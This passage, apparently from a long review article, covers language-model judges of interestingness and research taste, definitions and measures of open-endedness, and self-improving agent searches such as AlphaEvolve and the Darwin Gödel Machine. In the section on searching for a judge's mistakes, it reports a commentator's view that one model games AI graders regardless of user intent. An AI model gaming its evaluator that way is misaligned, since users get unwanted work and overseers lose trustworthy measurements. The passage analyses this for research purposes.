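| Formula and model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

When the model was also given the proof, it matched the formula on main results and named results and beat it on the curated lists. Gangloff thinks the model does better on those lists because it has learned which theorems people teach and survey.

The model's success could also have come from discussions of famous papers in its training data. Gangloff therefore tested it on 1,418 papers posted after its release, having it predict which results the authors chose to state in their introductions. It did slightly better on these than on older papers, so memorization doesn't explain its success. On the older papers, it had ranked the authors' choice higher in 66.9% of pairs, and the result that later papers cited higher in 59.1%.

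There also seems to be a shared taste that a model could learn. A single set of feature weights kept between 91% and 99% of the formula's success with each of the three groups in the table. Individual authors' preferences had only a small effect.

Two of Gangloff's harder tests come closer to what an open-ended search needs. In one, a language model wrote duller versions of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them or covering only a special case. With the most trivial versions removed, the judge put the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The formula scored 62%, but mostly because it could use the text leading up to the theorem, which had been written with that theorem in mind. OMNI also uses its model to tell worthwhile results from similar ones, though its boring tasks were much easier to spot.

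In the other test, the judge could barely tell a library's main definitions from its ordinary ones, ranking them correctly in 54.9% of pairs. Ranking them by how much later work used them was correct in 67.7%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. A good definition is therefore a kind of stepping stone, and the model was very poor at recognizing it. The judge was a mid-sized model from two years earlier, so a current frontier model might do better on all these tests.

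### Judging research proposals

Research ideas are harder to judge than theorems, because nobody has carried them out yet. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses scores from researchers who said they were confident, and consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

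The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would make the same choice in 77%. Nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models. The results give little sign that this kind of judgement is improving along with the models' other abilities.

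Human judgments are also an unreliable standard. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions and without selecting for confidence. The 77% figure applies to the cases where people were surest and the gap was widest. When researchers disagree with each other, a model can't reliably agree with them, and on most pairs of proposals there may be no settled opinion to match.

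Other tests compare models with what researchers later do instead of asking for opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. Together, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that researchers took up, but they rarely matched the researchers' concrete approaches. *TastyBench*, an early project, found frontier models poor at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, though its creators doubt that citations measure taste well.

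Models may do better at judging finished work. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported on a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra graded the results. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases.

### Why models choose experiments better than ideas

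A model beat human experts on another test of research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design one experiment after another for eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end processor. For each problem, the researchers measured the computing time a model needed to match the best of at least two human experts. If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier was 2.

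Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

In *TasteVal*, the model is given a problem and gets a score after each experiment, so it can start with a mediocre idea and try another if it fails. In *TASTE*, it compares two proposals once and gets no feedback on what either would have led to. *TasteVal* also scores models by how well their ideas work, while *TASTE* scores them by whether they agree with researchers, so a model could lose marks on *TASTE* for choosing the better proposal if researchers preferred the other one.

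Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the score on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Both drops are in the expected direction, but with only four problems neither is statistically significant. With the score hidden, the models built their own tests.

The successful runs also did not depend on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so these problems may not require any.

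Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

A search like OMNI falls between the two kinds of test because it quickly shows whether an agent can learn a task but may never show whether the task was worth learning. The evidence from *TasteVal* supports the method's test of learnability, while the weaker results on proposals and definitions apply to its judgment of which tasks are worth learning.

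### Past taste and new discoveries

A model that learned its taste from existing writing may undervalue whatever departs from that writing. Picbreeder's skull came from pictures that looked nothing like a skull, and a judge with conventional taste might have discarded them. The result on definitions also suggests this, since the judge missed things that became valuable later.

Faldor and colleagues reply that a model may generalise beyond what people have written if it is also given a growing archive of discoveries, but they say this still needs study. Gangloff's test on recent papers offers some support, although picking out the main results of ordinary new papers is very different from recognising a break with tradition.

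In *IdeaTaste*, experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to the models' most unusual ideas, which no human paper shared. This suggests that those ideas were mostly weak, not overlooked opportunities. But the experts have conventional tastes, so the review can't rule out that they missed something.

A more practical defence is that a judge whose only job is to reject dull repetition doesn't need to recognise great discoveries. Its mistakes then do less harm if the program can undo them. OMNI keeps boring tasks on its list and has the model judge them again as the agent improves. OMNI-EPIC discards them, so a stepping stone that the model rejects is lost unless the program happens to propose it again. Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how useful they turn out to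 be. This would take more resources, but the program would have evidence of a definition's usefulness before deciding whether to keep it.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The other worry is that a search will find candidates the judge overrates. Some of this happens even if no candidate is designed to fool the judge. Suppose each rating is a candidate's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 100 candidates will have a rating about 3.5 above average, and half of that will be error. With 10,000 candidates, the top rating rises to about 5.4 above average, and half of that is still error.

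In this example, extending the search is still worthwhile because it raises the winner's true value from about 1.8 to 2.7. It would not be worthwhile if the judge made a few enormous mistakes, because a longer search would then mostly find more of them. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback seems to show a mild version of this problem, since people agreed less with the model about the texts it rated highest.

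Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to fail once a search optimises against it, for example by training a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. OMNI's experiments involve very little of this optimisation. In two of them, the model labelled tasks from a fixed list, which could not change in response to its labels. OMNI-EPIC involves more, because the program can keep proposing tasks until the model accepts one, but it doesn't train the task generator on the model's judgements.

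Stronger models may find a judge's weaknesses without such training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the impression in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That is one commentator's view of a model in use, and no experiment has measured how much this tendency would distort an open-ended search.

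Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback. This should remove errors as people notice them, but it also changes the standard while the search is running. Requiring candidates to pass another test helps without changing the standard. In OMNI, a task must produce learning progress and the model must judge it interesting, so a pointless task that no agent can learn fails even if the model rates it highly. The extra test doesn't exclude pointless tasks that agents can learn, which were the reason for using a judge.

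### What a frozen judge fixes

Suppose the people running a search choose a judge model and a prompt, and the search cannot change either. The judge is then a function J(x, A), where x is the new candidate and A is the part of the archive given to the model. If the model runs without randomness, the same x and A always give the same verdict. By the definition used here, J is a fixed objective, just as validation accuracy is.

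People can write J down, because it consists of the model's weights and about a page of instructions. They could store a copy and later prove that nobody had altered it. But a reader can't tell from billions of numbers what the judge will rate as interesting. The people who chose J know roughly what they asked for, and can learn more only by trying examples. They didn't set its standard of interestingness, which came from the model's training, and another company may have done that training for other purposes.

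Part of a model's judgment of interestingness can be written as a formula. Gangloff's formula matched the model on main results and named results, and the signs of its weights show that it favours long proofs of short statements that draw on several subfields. Someone inspecting the formula could learn something about which theorems a search would keep. But the formula and the model together did better than either alone, so the formula did not capture everything the model contributed.

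As in novelty search, the model's judgments still change as the archive grows. A task such as "cross a bridge with moving segments" may be interesting at first but boring after the program has archived ten such bridges.

OMNI-EPIC moves further from a fixed objective because its agents don't train on J at all. They train on reward functions that a model writes during the run. An exemption based only on the judge would cover OMNI-EPIC, but one based on what the agents learn to do would not. Running the judge on a company's server creates a simpler problem, since the company may update the model partway through the run, which would change the objective even though the search itself didn't change it.

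## Open-endedness defined, measured and disputed

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. OMNI-EPIC's judge evaluates one task at a time, so even if every evaluation is right, the run may stop producing anything new after a week. The term "open-endedness" became prominent in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, where researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to measure it.

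### The formal definition

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as robots, proofs or successive versions of a program. The observer studies the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the artifacts.

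The system is novel if:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet something harder to predict later on. The system is learnable if:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here, seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. The expected losses in this example do so:

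| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on X₄ | Loss on X₅ | Loss on X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new. The system could be open-ended for an engineering student.

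The definition leaves interestingness to the observer's loss function and doesn't mention it separately. For example, a student reading research papers may try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. The observer must fix the loss function without knowing the system. Otherwise, it could ignore the system's artifacts and make up more rewarding ones. Someone still has to decide which features matter, as with a behaviour description.

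### Five systems put to the test

A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer has learned the distribution, no later picture is harder to predict than any other, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching to new, arbitrary kinds of static, each switch is a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones, so the sequence isn't learnable.

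**A converging optimiser.** A tuning program that finds the best settings and keeps returning them is not novel. A program that approaches the best score without reaching it is harder to classify. Suppose its error rate keeps halving, from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1% and so on, and an observer always predicts the last value seen. After the first result, the observer's predictions for the next three are wrong by 4, 6 and 7 percentage points, and seeing each further result improves them. Both conditions hold, although the gains are shrinking towards zero. An observer who notices the halving predicts every result and finds no novelty. The definition sets no minimum for how much the loss must rise, so a naive observer can count diminishing returns as open-endedness.

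In AlphaGo's case, the artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Its winning moves looked improbable to human experts, and people who studied its play could do better against it. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended for human experts because it still kept finding ways to beat them. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version by its results against that strategy, would find none of them novel. An average player would eventually find its play too strange to learn from. A system can be open-ended in this sense without exploring the whole game. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

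POET mutates obstacle courses into ones that an observer would not have predicted. Each mutation is small, so seeing a course's ancestors makes the course easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues therefore count POET as open-ended, but they expect it to plateau once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

**A language model with fixed weights** is not open-ended to an observer who can model its training data, because that observer can eventually learn the same distribution as the model. People can't remember that much, so a model may seem open-ended to them over a broad enough range of subjects. Hughes and colleagues add that the argument weakens when a model works from a changing context. With some outside test of validity, a program could in principle keep recombining ideas in new ways. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) therefore places many current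 systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

### Novelty without improvement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given expected reward, ρ:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

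Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the information that the choice of action contains about those facts. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards for which B, averaged over time, grows at least in proportion to time.

With eight slot machines, for example, three bits are enough to identify the best one. No reward can require more information than that, so the environment isn't open-ended, however long the agent plays.

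Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. A switch chosen blindly lowers the reward by 1 on average, so the agent has to learn which switches have positive values, and there are always more of these to find.

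The environment remains open-ended if a formula maps the expected reward into the range from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore have endless useful things to learn even if its reward has an upper limit. Zhu and Van Roy's results answer the objection to Hughes and colleagues' definition by tying new information to better performance. The results cover only bandits, which are simple problems in which actions don't change the environment.

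### Measures from artificial life

Evolution has no overall reward to measure, so researchers in artificial life looked at what survives. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species, a counter that rises by one for every time step the component exists. They calculate three statistics from these counters:

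- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the sum of their counters divided by diversity.
- **New activity** is the sum of the counters of components that have only recently lasted long enough to seem useful, divided by diversity.

If three components have lasted 10, 6 and 2 steps, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 6. If a component counts as newly useful when it has lasted between 5 and 7 steps, only the second qualifies, so new activity is its 6 steps divided by the diversity of 3, or 2.

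Components can also last by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a "neutral shadow" of each simulation, in which births and deaths happen at the same times but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Comparing the two shows how long a component must last before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. They then sort systems into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
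|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | The neutral shadows |
| Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at moderate mutation rates and suitable settings |
| Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. "Unbounded" means that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Adding a similar requirement to Hughes and colleagues' definition would exclude an optimiser whose error keeps halving.

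The fossil evidence came from two collections, one with 7,111 families and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which weakens this evidence. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish roughly estimated that splitting one supercontinent into six would multiply diversity by about 3.5, because species on separate continents evolve separately. Some of the growth may therefore be due to geography.

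The test may also be too easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to pass it. In one, parasites spread across a grid by matching the fixed 32-bit patterns of their hosts. Maley reported unbounded activity in this model and concluded that open-endedness must involve something more if such a dull model could pass.

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform their Environment*, Channon replied that this model had less new activity than its shadow and that Maley had examined only its early growth. Channon presented Geb, a 20-by-20 world in which agents with evolving neural networks fight and reproduce, as the first autonomous artificial system to pass. Geb passed because its mean activity was unbounded, although its diversity was bounded.

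Channon then found faults in the test. The shadow drifts away from the real run over time, which makes the comparison less meaningful, and mean activity can grow forever because a single component never dies out. Channon reset the shadow every 1,000 steps and used the median as well as the mean, and Geb still passed. But as Geb's agents became more complex, their new behaviours became impossible to identify in practice. A human observer might therefore find Geb unlearnable, and it would then fail Hughes and colleagues' definition.

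*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still calls Bedau and colleagues' classification the best available method, despite its limited use. It notes that the statistics don't show whether new activity builds on earlier activity.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, ask what produces open-endedness instead of how to detect it. Their four conditions are:

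1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

In Chromaria, creatures meet the second condition by becoming part of the ground where later creatures can settle. Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't require evolution, so it can cover a program like AlphaGo.

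### Do artificial systems level off?

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Larger task spaces delay the plateau but don't necessarily prevent it. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible tasks, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited tasks and the size of the agent's network. They call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month. Enhanced POET's count of new challenges was still rising after 12 days, though its creators expect it to flatten too.

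Geb is the main counterexample, but it wasn't reliable. Of the 20 runs with the revised test, three effectively ended in extinction and two stagnated.

*TerraLingua* (2026) reports open-ended dynamics in a world of language-model agents that leave texts for one another. Its results also show why counting new things is not enough to measure open-endedness. Two versions of the world produced novelty faster than the standard version, but their texts scored lower for complexity (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.68). The extra novelty was mostly noise that didn't build up into longer lines of work. The researchers therefore also required texts to persist, build on earlier ones and become more complex. A finite run can meet this standard, but that doesn't show the process would continue.

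No physical system could continue forever. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a finite system can't produce unlimited novelty by itself, so endless novelty would have to come from outside. Maley notes that the diversity of life on Earth can't exceed the number of molecules available, and requires only that diversity keep growing until a system nears its limits. In practice, the important question is how long a system takes to level off and what it produces before then.

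### Is open-endedness essential for superhuman AI?

Hughes and colleagues think that it is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. Those tasks include making discoveries, which is how people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology.
3. A system that makes discoveries beyond those of any human must keep producing things that surprise people and that people can learn from.
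4. A superhuman AI must therefore be open-ended for human observers.
5. Training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce this ability, because such data rarely record how people arrived at their discoveries.
6. The fastest route is therefore to combine large models with open-ended algorithms that form ideas, test them and learn from the results.

The third premise assumes that people will keep being able to understand an AI's discoveries. If the discoveries became too difficult for anyone to understand, the AI would no longer be open-ended for human observers, but it would still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues recognise that learnability can fail in this way and treat it as a safety problem. It is also a problem for their claim that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, unless they choose an observer more capable than a human.

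The fifth premise is about efficiency. Hughes and colleagues accept that any superhuman AI will have trained on some finite body of data, but doubt that people could efficiently collect it beforehand. They also acknowledge that a process for building general AI need not be open-ended. For example, a process whose objective was to pass a Turing test could stop once it succeeded.

The strongest objection comes from recent mathematics, where AI systems have made major discoveries while pursuing fixed goals that a program can check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an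 Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released the same month. It shows that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2.

These results show that a search can discover something important while keeping a fixed goal. They don't refute the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because the matrix result was both new to people and learnable by them. Many researchers had expected a different matrix exponent, and Maier reports that others have since re-proved the faster method behind the result. AlphaGo, Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system, also had a fixed objective.

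The remaining disagreement is about who chooses the problems. Mathematicians had already posed both questions, and a search for a proof can stop when it finds one. A system that chose its own questions would need a way to recognise good ones, which a proof checker can't provide.

### The vocabulary and verifier gaps

Cao and Yang wrote *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) before the November proofs, but their account fits them. They argue that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in mathematics and programming. They describe two gaps between this and open-ended discovery. It is hard to invent concepts and make them reusable (the vocabulary gap), and hard to judge a new concept before anyone has seen what it makes possible (the verifier gap).

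They test whether a new concept π is worth adding to a language by comparing the lengths of solutions to a family of tasks F:

length of π's definition + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summed over every task f in F

L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to f that the search can find within its budget, and L′(f) is the corresponding length once π is available. Suppose ten tasks each need a solution of 100 symbols. A concept that takes 200 symbols to define and shortens each solution to 60 reduces the total from 1,000 symbols to 800, including the definition. Cao and Yang also require that the concept make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable.

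The two conditions don't combine well. Cao and Yang give an unsolvable task an infinite length, so if any task in F was unsolvable before, the right-hand side is infinite. Any concept that makes every task in F solvable then meets the first condition, however clumsy its definition. The comparison is more useful if it covers only tasks that were already solvable.

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, make the related point that a search can't express a variable that its representation leaves out and can't reliably find a property that its evaluator ignores. More computation wouldn't remove either limit. The original POET, for example, could never produce an obstacle type missing from its list, and the five-minute score in *autoresearch* doesn't reward a change that helps only after hours of training.

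The first limit is less strict for a search that writes general-purpose code or mathematics, because it can define new concepts as it goes. The hard part is finding useful ones within its budget. Cao and Yang acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program-writing system, already defines new concepts in a limited way. It turns recurring pieces of its solutions into functions and uses them on later tasks, although people supply the tasks and the evaluator.

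*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes Banzhaf and colleagues' stricter standard for open-endedness. A system must keep changing the model that describes it, or the terms in which people write that model. New examples of what the model already describes don't count. If POET's list of obstacle types is the model, a course with wider gaps is only a new example, so the original POET would fail this standard while still meeting Hughes and colleagues' definition.

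The verifier gap is harder to close. A drug trial may take years, but researchers know what would count as success. Much of the value of a concept such as entropy or the gene came from later theories and experiments that nobody could have described without it. Gangloff's results with mathematical definitions fit this account, because later use identified the main definitions much better than the language model did.

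Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless concepts until a use for them appears, as scientists with different interests do collectively. Yang and colleagues propose letting a system revise its problem, representation and tests in response to outside evidence. Their example is GALILEO, a drug-discovery system in which laboratory results changed the molecules, the suspected mechanisms and the choice of later tests. This shows that such revision can work in one field, but Yang and colleagues don't claim it proves a general ability.

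### Three properties that can come apart

A search without a fixed objective need not be open-ended, and neither property guarantees unlimited improvement. Each can occur without the other two:

| Example | No fixed objective | Open-ended | Unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromaria with no minimal criterion | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo, judged by human experts | No | Yes, for a time | No |
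| A program that adds 1 to a number forever | No | No | Yes |

In Soros and colleagues' Chromaria experiments, every run without a minimal criterion stagnated. AlphaGo kept surprising and teaching experts while it pursued a fixed objective, but its win rate can't exceed 100%. If a program's objective is to produce the largest number it can, its score rises without limit, although anyone who has seen a few outputs can predict the rest.

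An exemption for systems with a fixed objective would depend only on the first of these properties. It would cover AlphaGo and the counting program, but not the version of Chromaria in which evolution stalled.

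## Search that improves AI systems themselves

Some searches look for better AI systems or better parts of them, such as the code that trains a model or the tools an agent uses. If such a search succeeds, the AI it produces may help run the next search, whereas AlphaGo's training made it better only at Go. Most of these systems still optimize a metric that people chose beforehand. They differ in how much of themselves they can rewrite, and a few can also write or replace the evaluator.

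### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short Python functions, which a program then scored. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, works on whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its cycle:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
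2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models read the prompt and propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best correct programs enter the archive, and the cycle returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve can keep its archive varied by using a MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by features such as length, or by using "islands", which are separate populations that evolve side by side. Both methods let the search build on programs other than its current best.

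AlphaEvolve's users typically provide its evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and the system doesn't change it during a run. People often change it between runs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, participants spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Each run had a fixed objective, but they chose the next run's objective partly in response to what the last run had found.

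Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a scheduling rule discovered by the system recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also reports that AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, which is roughly the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

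AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its proposals, and Google DeepMind reported that it has helped to make training Gemini models faster. This becomes a self-improvement loop if the newer models propose better changes, but Google DeepMind did not measure whether the faster training led to better proposals.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

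Their candidates are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and the surrounding code that gives it instructions and tools. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Agents can rewrite this surrounding code but not the model's weights. The search works as follows:

1. The archive starts with one agent.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
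3. The parent studies records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
4. The program tests the resulting agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, however low its score. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The search returns to step 2.

Step 5 is a minimal criterion, and it preserves weak agents as possible stepping stones. Step 2 then gives every archived agent some chance of becoming a parent. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reuses this rule in a later system and writes an agent's weight in the draw as

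weight = σ(10 × (s − s̄)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the agent's score from 0 to 1, s̄ is the average of the top three scores, c is the agent's number of offspring, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If s̄ is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.3 and has no offspring gets 0.12. The second agent is therefore slightly more likely to be the next parent.

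Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents change existing Python projects, and in Polyglot, they solve programming tasks in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. It rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing files by line and replacing exact pieces of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

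### What the archive and self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with no archive, which always modified the latest agent, barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. But it is a weak baseline, because it had to build on every change that left the agent working, even if the change made the agent worse. The version that always modified the best agent could ignore those changes, so comparing against it is a better test of whether weaker ancestors are worth keeping. In that comparison, keeping them added about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench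 and 8 on Polyglot.

The winning SWE-bench agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their own parents, but the search went on to build better agents from them. A search that accepted only improvements in the benchmark score would have abandoned this line, so the benchmark was deceptive in the same way as the maze.

In one version of the system, the first agent made every modification, to test whether improved agents are better at improving agents. They seem to be, since the full system scored about 10 points higher than this version on both benchmarks. About 51% of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 33% in this version.

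These comparisons are informative but imprecise. A difference of 8 points on Polyglot is only four tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each reduced version. They also did not test whether gains speed up as the agents improve. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a later analysis of the published figures, concludes that the figures do not prove unbounded self-improvement.

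The improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models to varying degrees. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the first agent when switched to either of two Claude models.

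The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed objective. People chose the benchmarks, and the agents cannot change them or the rules for running the archive. Zhang and colleagues still describe its exploration as open-ended, and they suggest that a later version could also evolve its tasks, so that a single objective would no longer constrain self-improvement.

### Judging agents by their descendants

A benchmark measures how well an agent solves coding tasks, but a search must also identify which agents will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's performance is only loosely related to that of its descendants. The measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot with the best score later found among an agent's descendants.

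Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks passed by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A is the better coder, but the combined pass rate of each agent and its descendants is 33% for A and 53% for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B as a parent. Its estimates had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success.

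Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to an agent's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel Machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. A real search has to estimate an agent's potential from the descendants produced so far, so it has little evidence about a new agent.

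The Huxley-Gödel Machine also saves computation by deciding after each test whether to test an agent again or create a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new agent on a batch of tasks right away, even if the agent fails the first nine.

Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. Its saving in computation was clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231. On Polyglot, it scored higher and used 347 hours compared with 2,385.

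These systems use SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. In a longer run on all 500, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks outside that set, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. A leading human-designed agent using the same model solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the resulting agent.

### Faster search and better diagnosis

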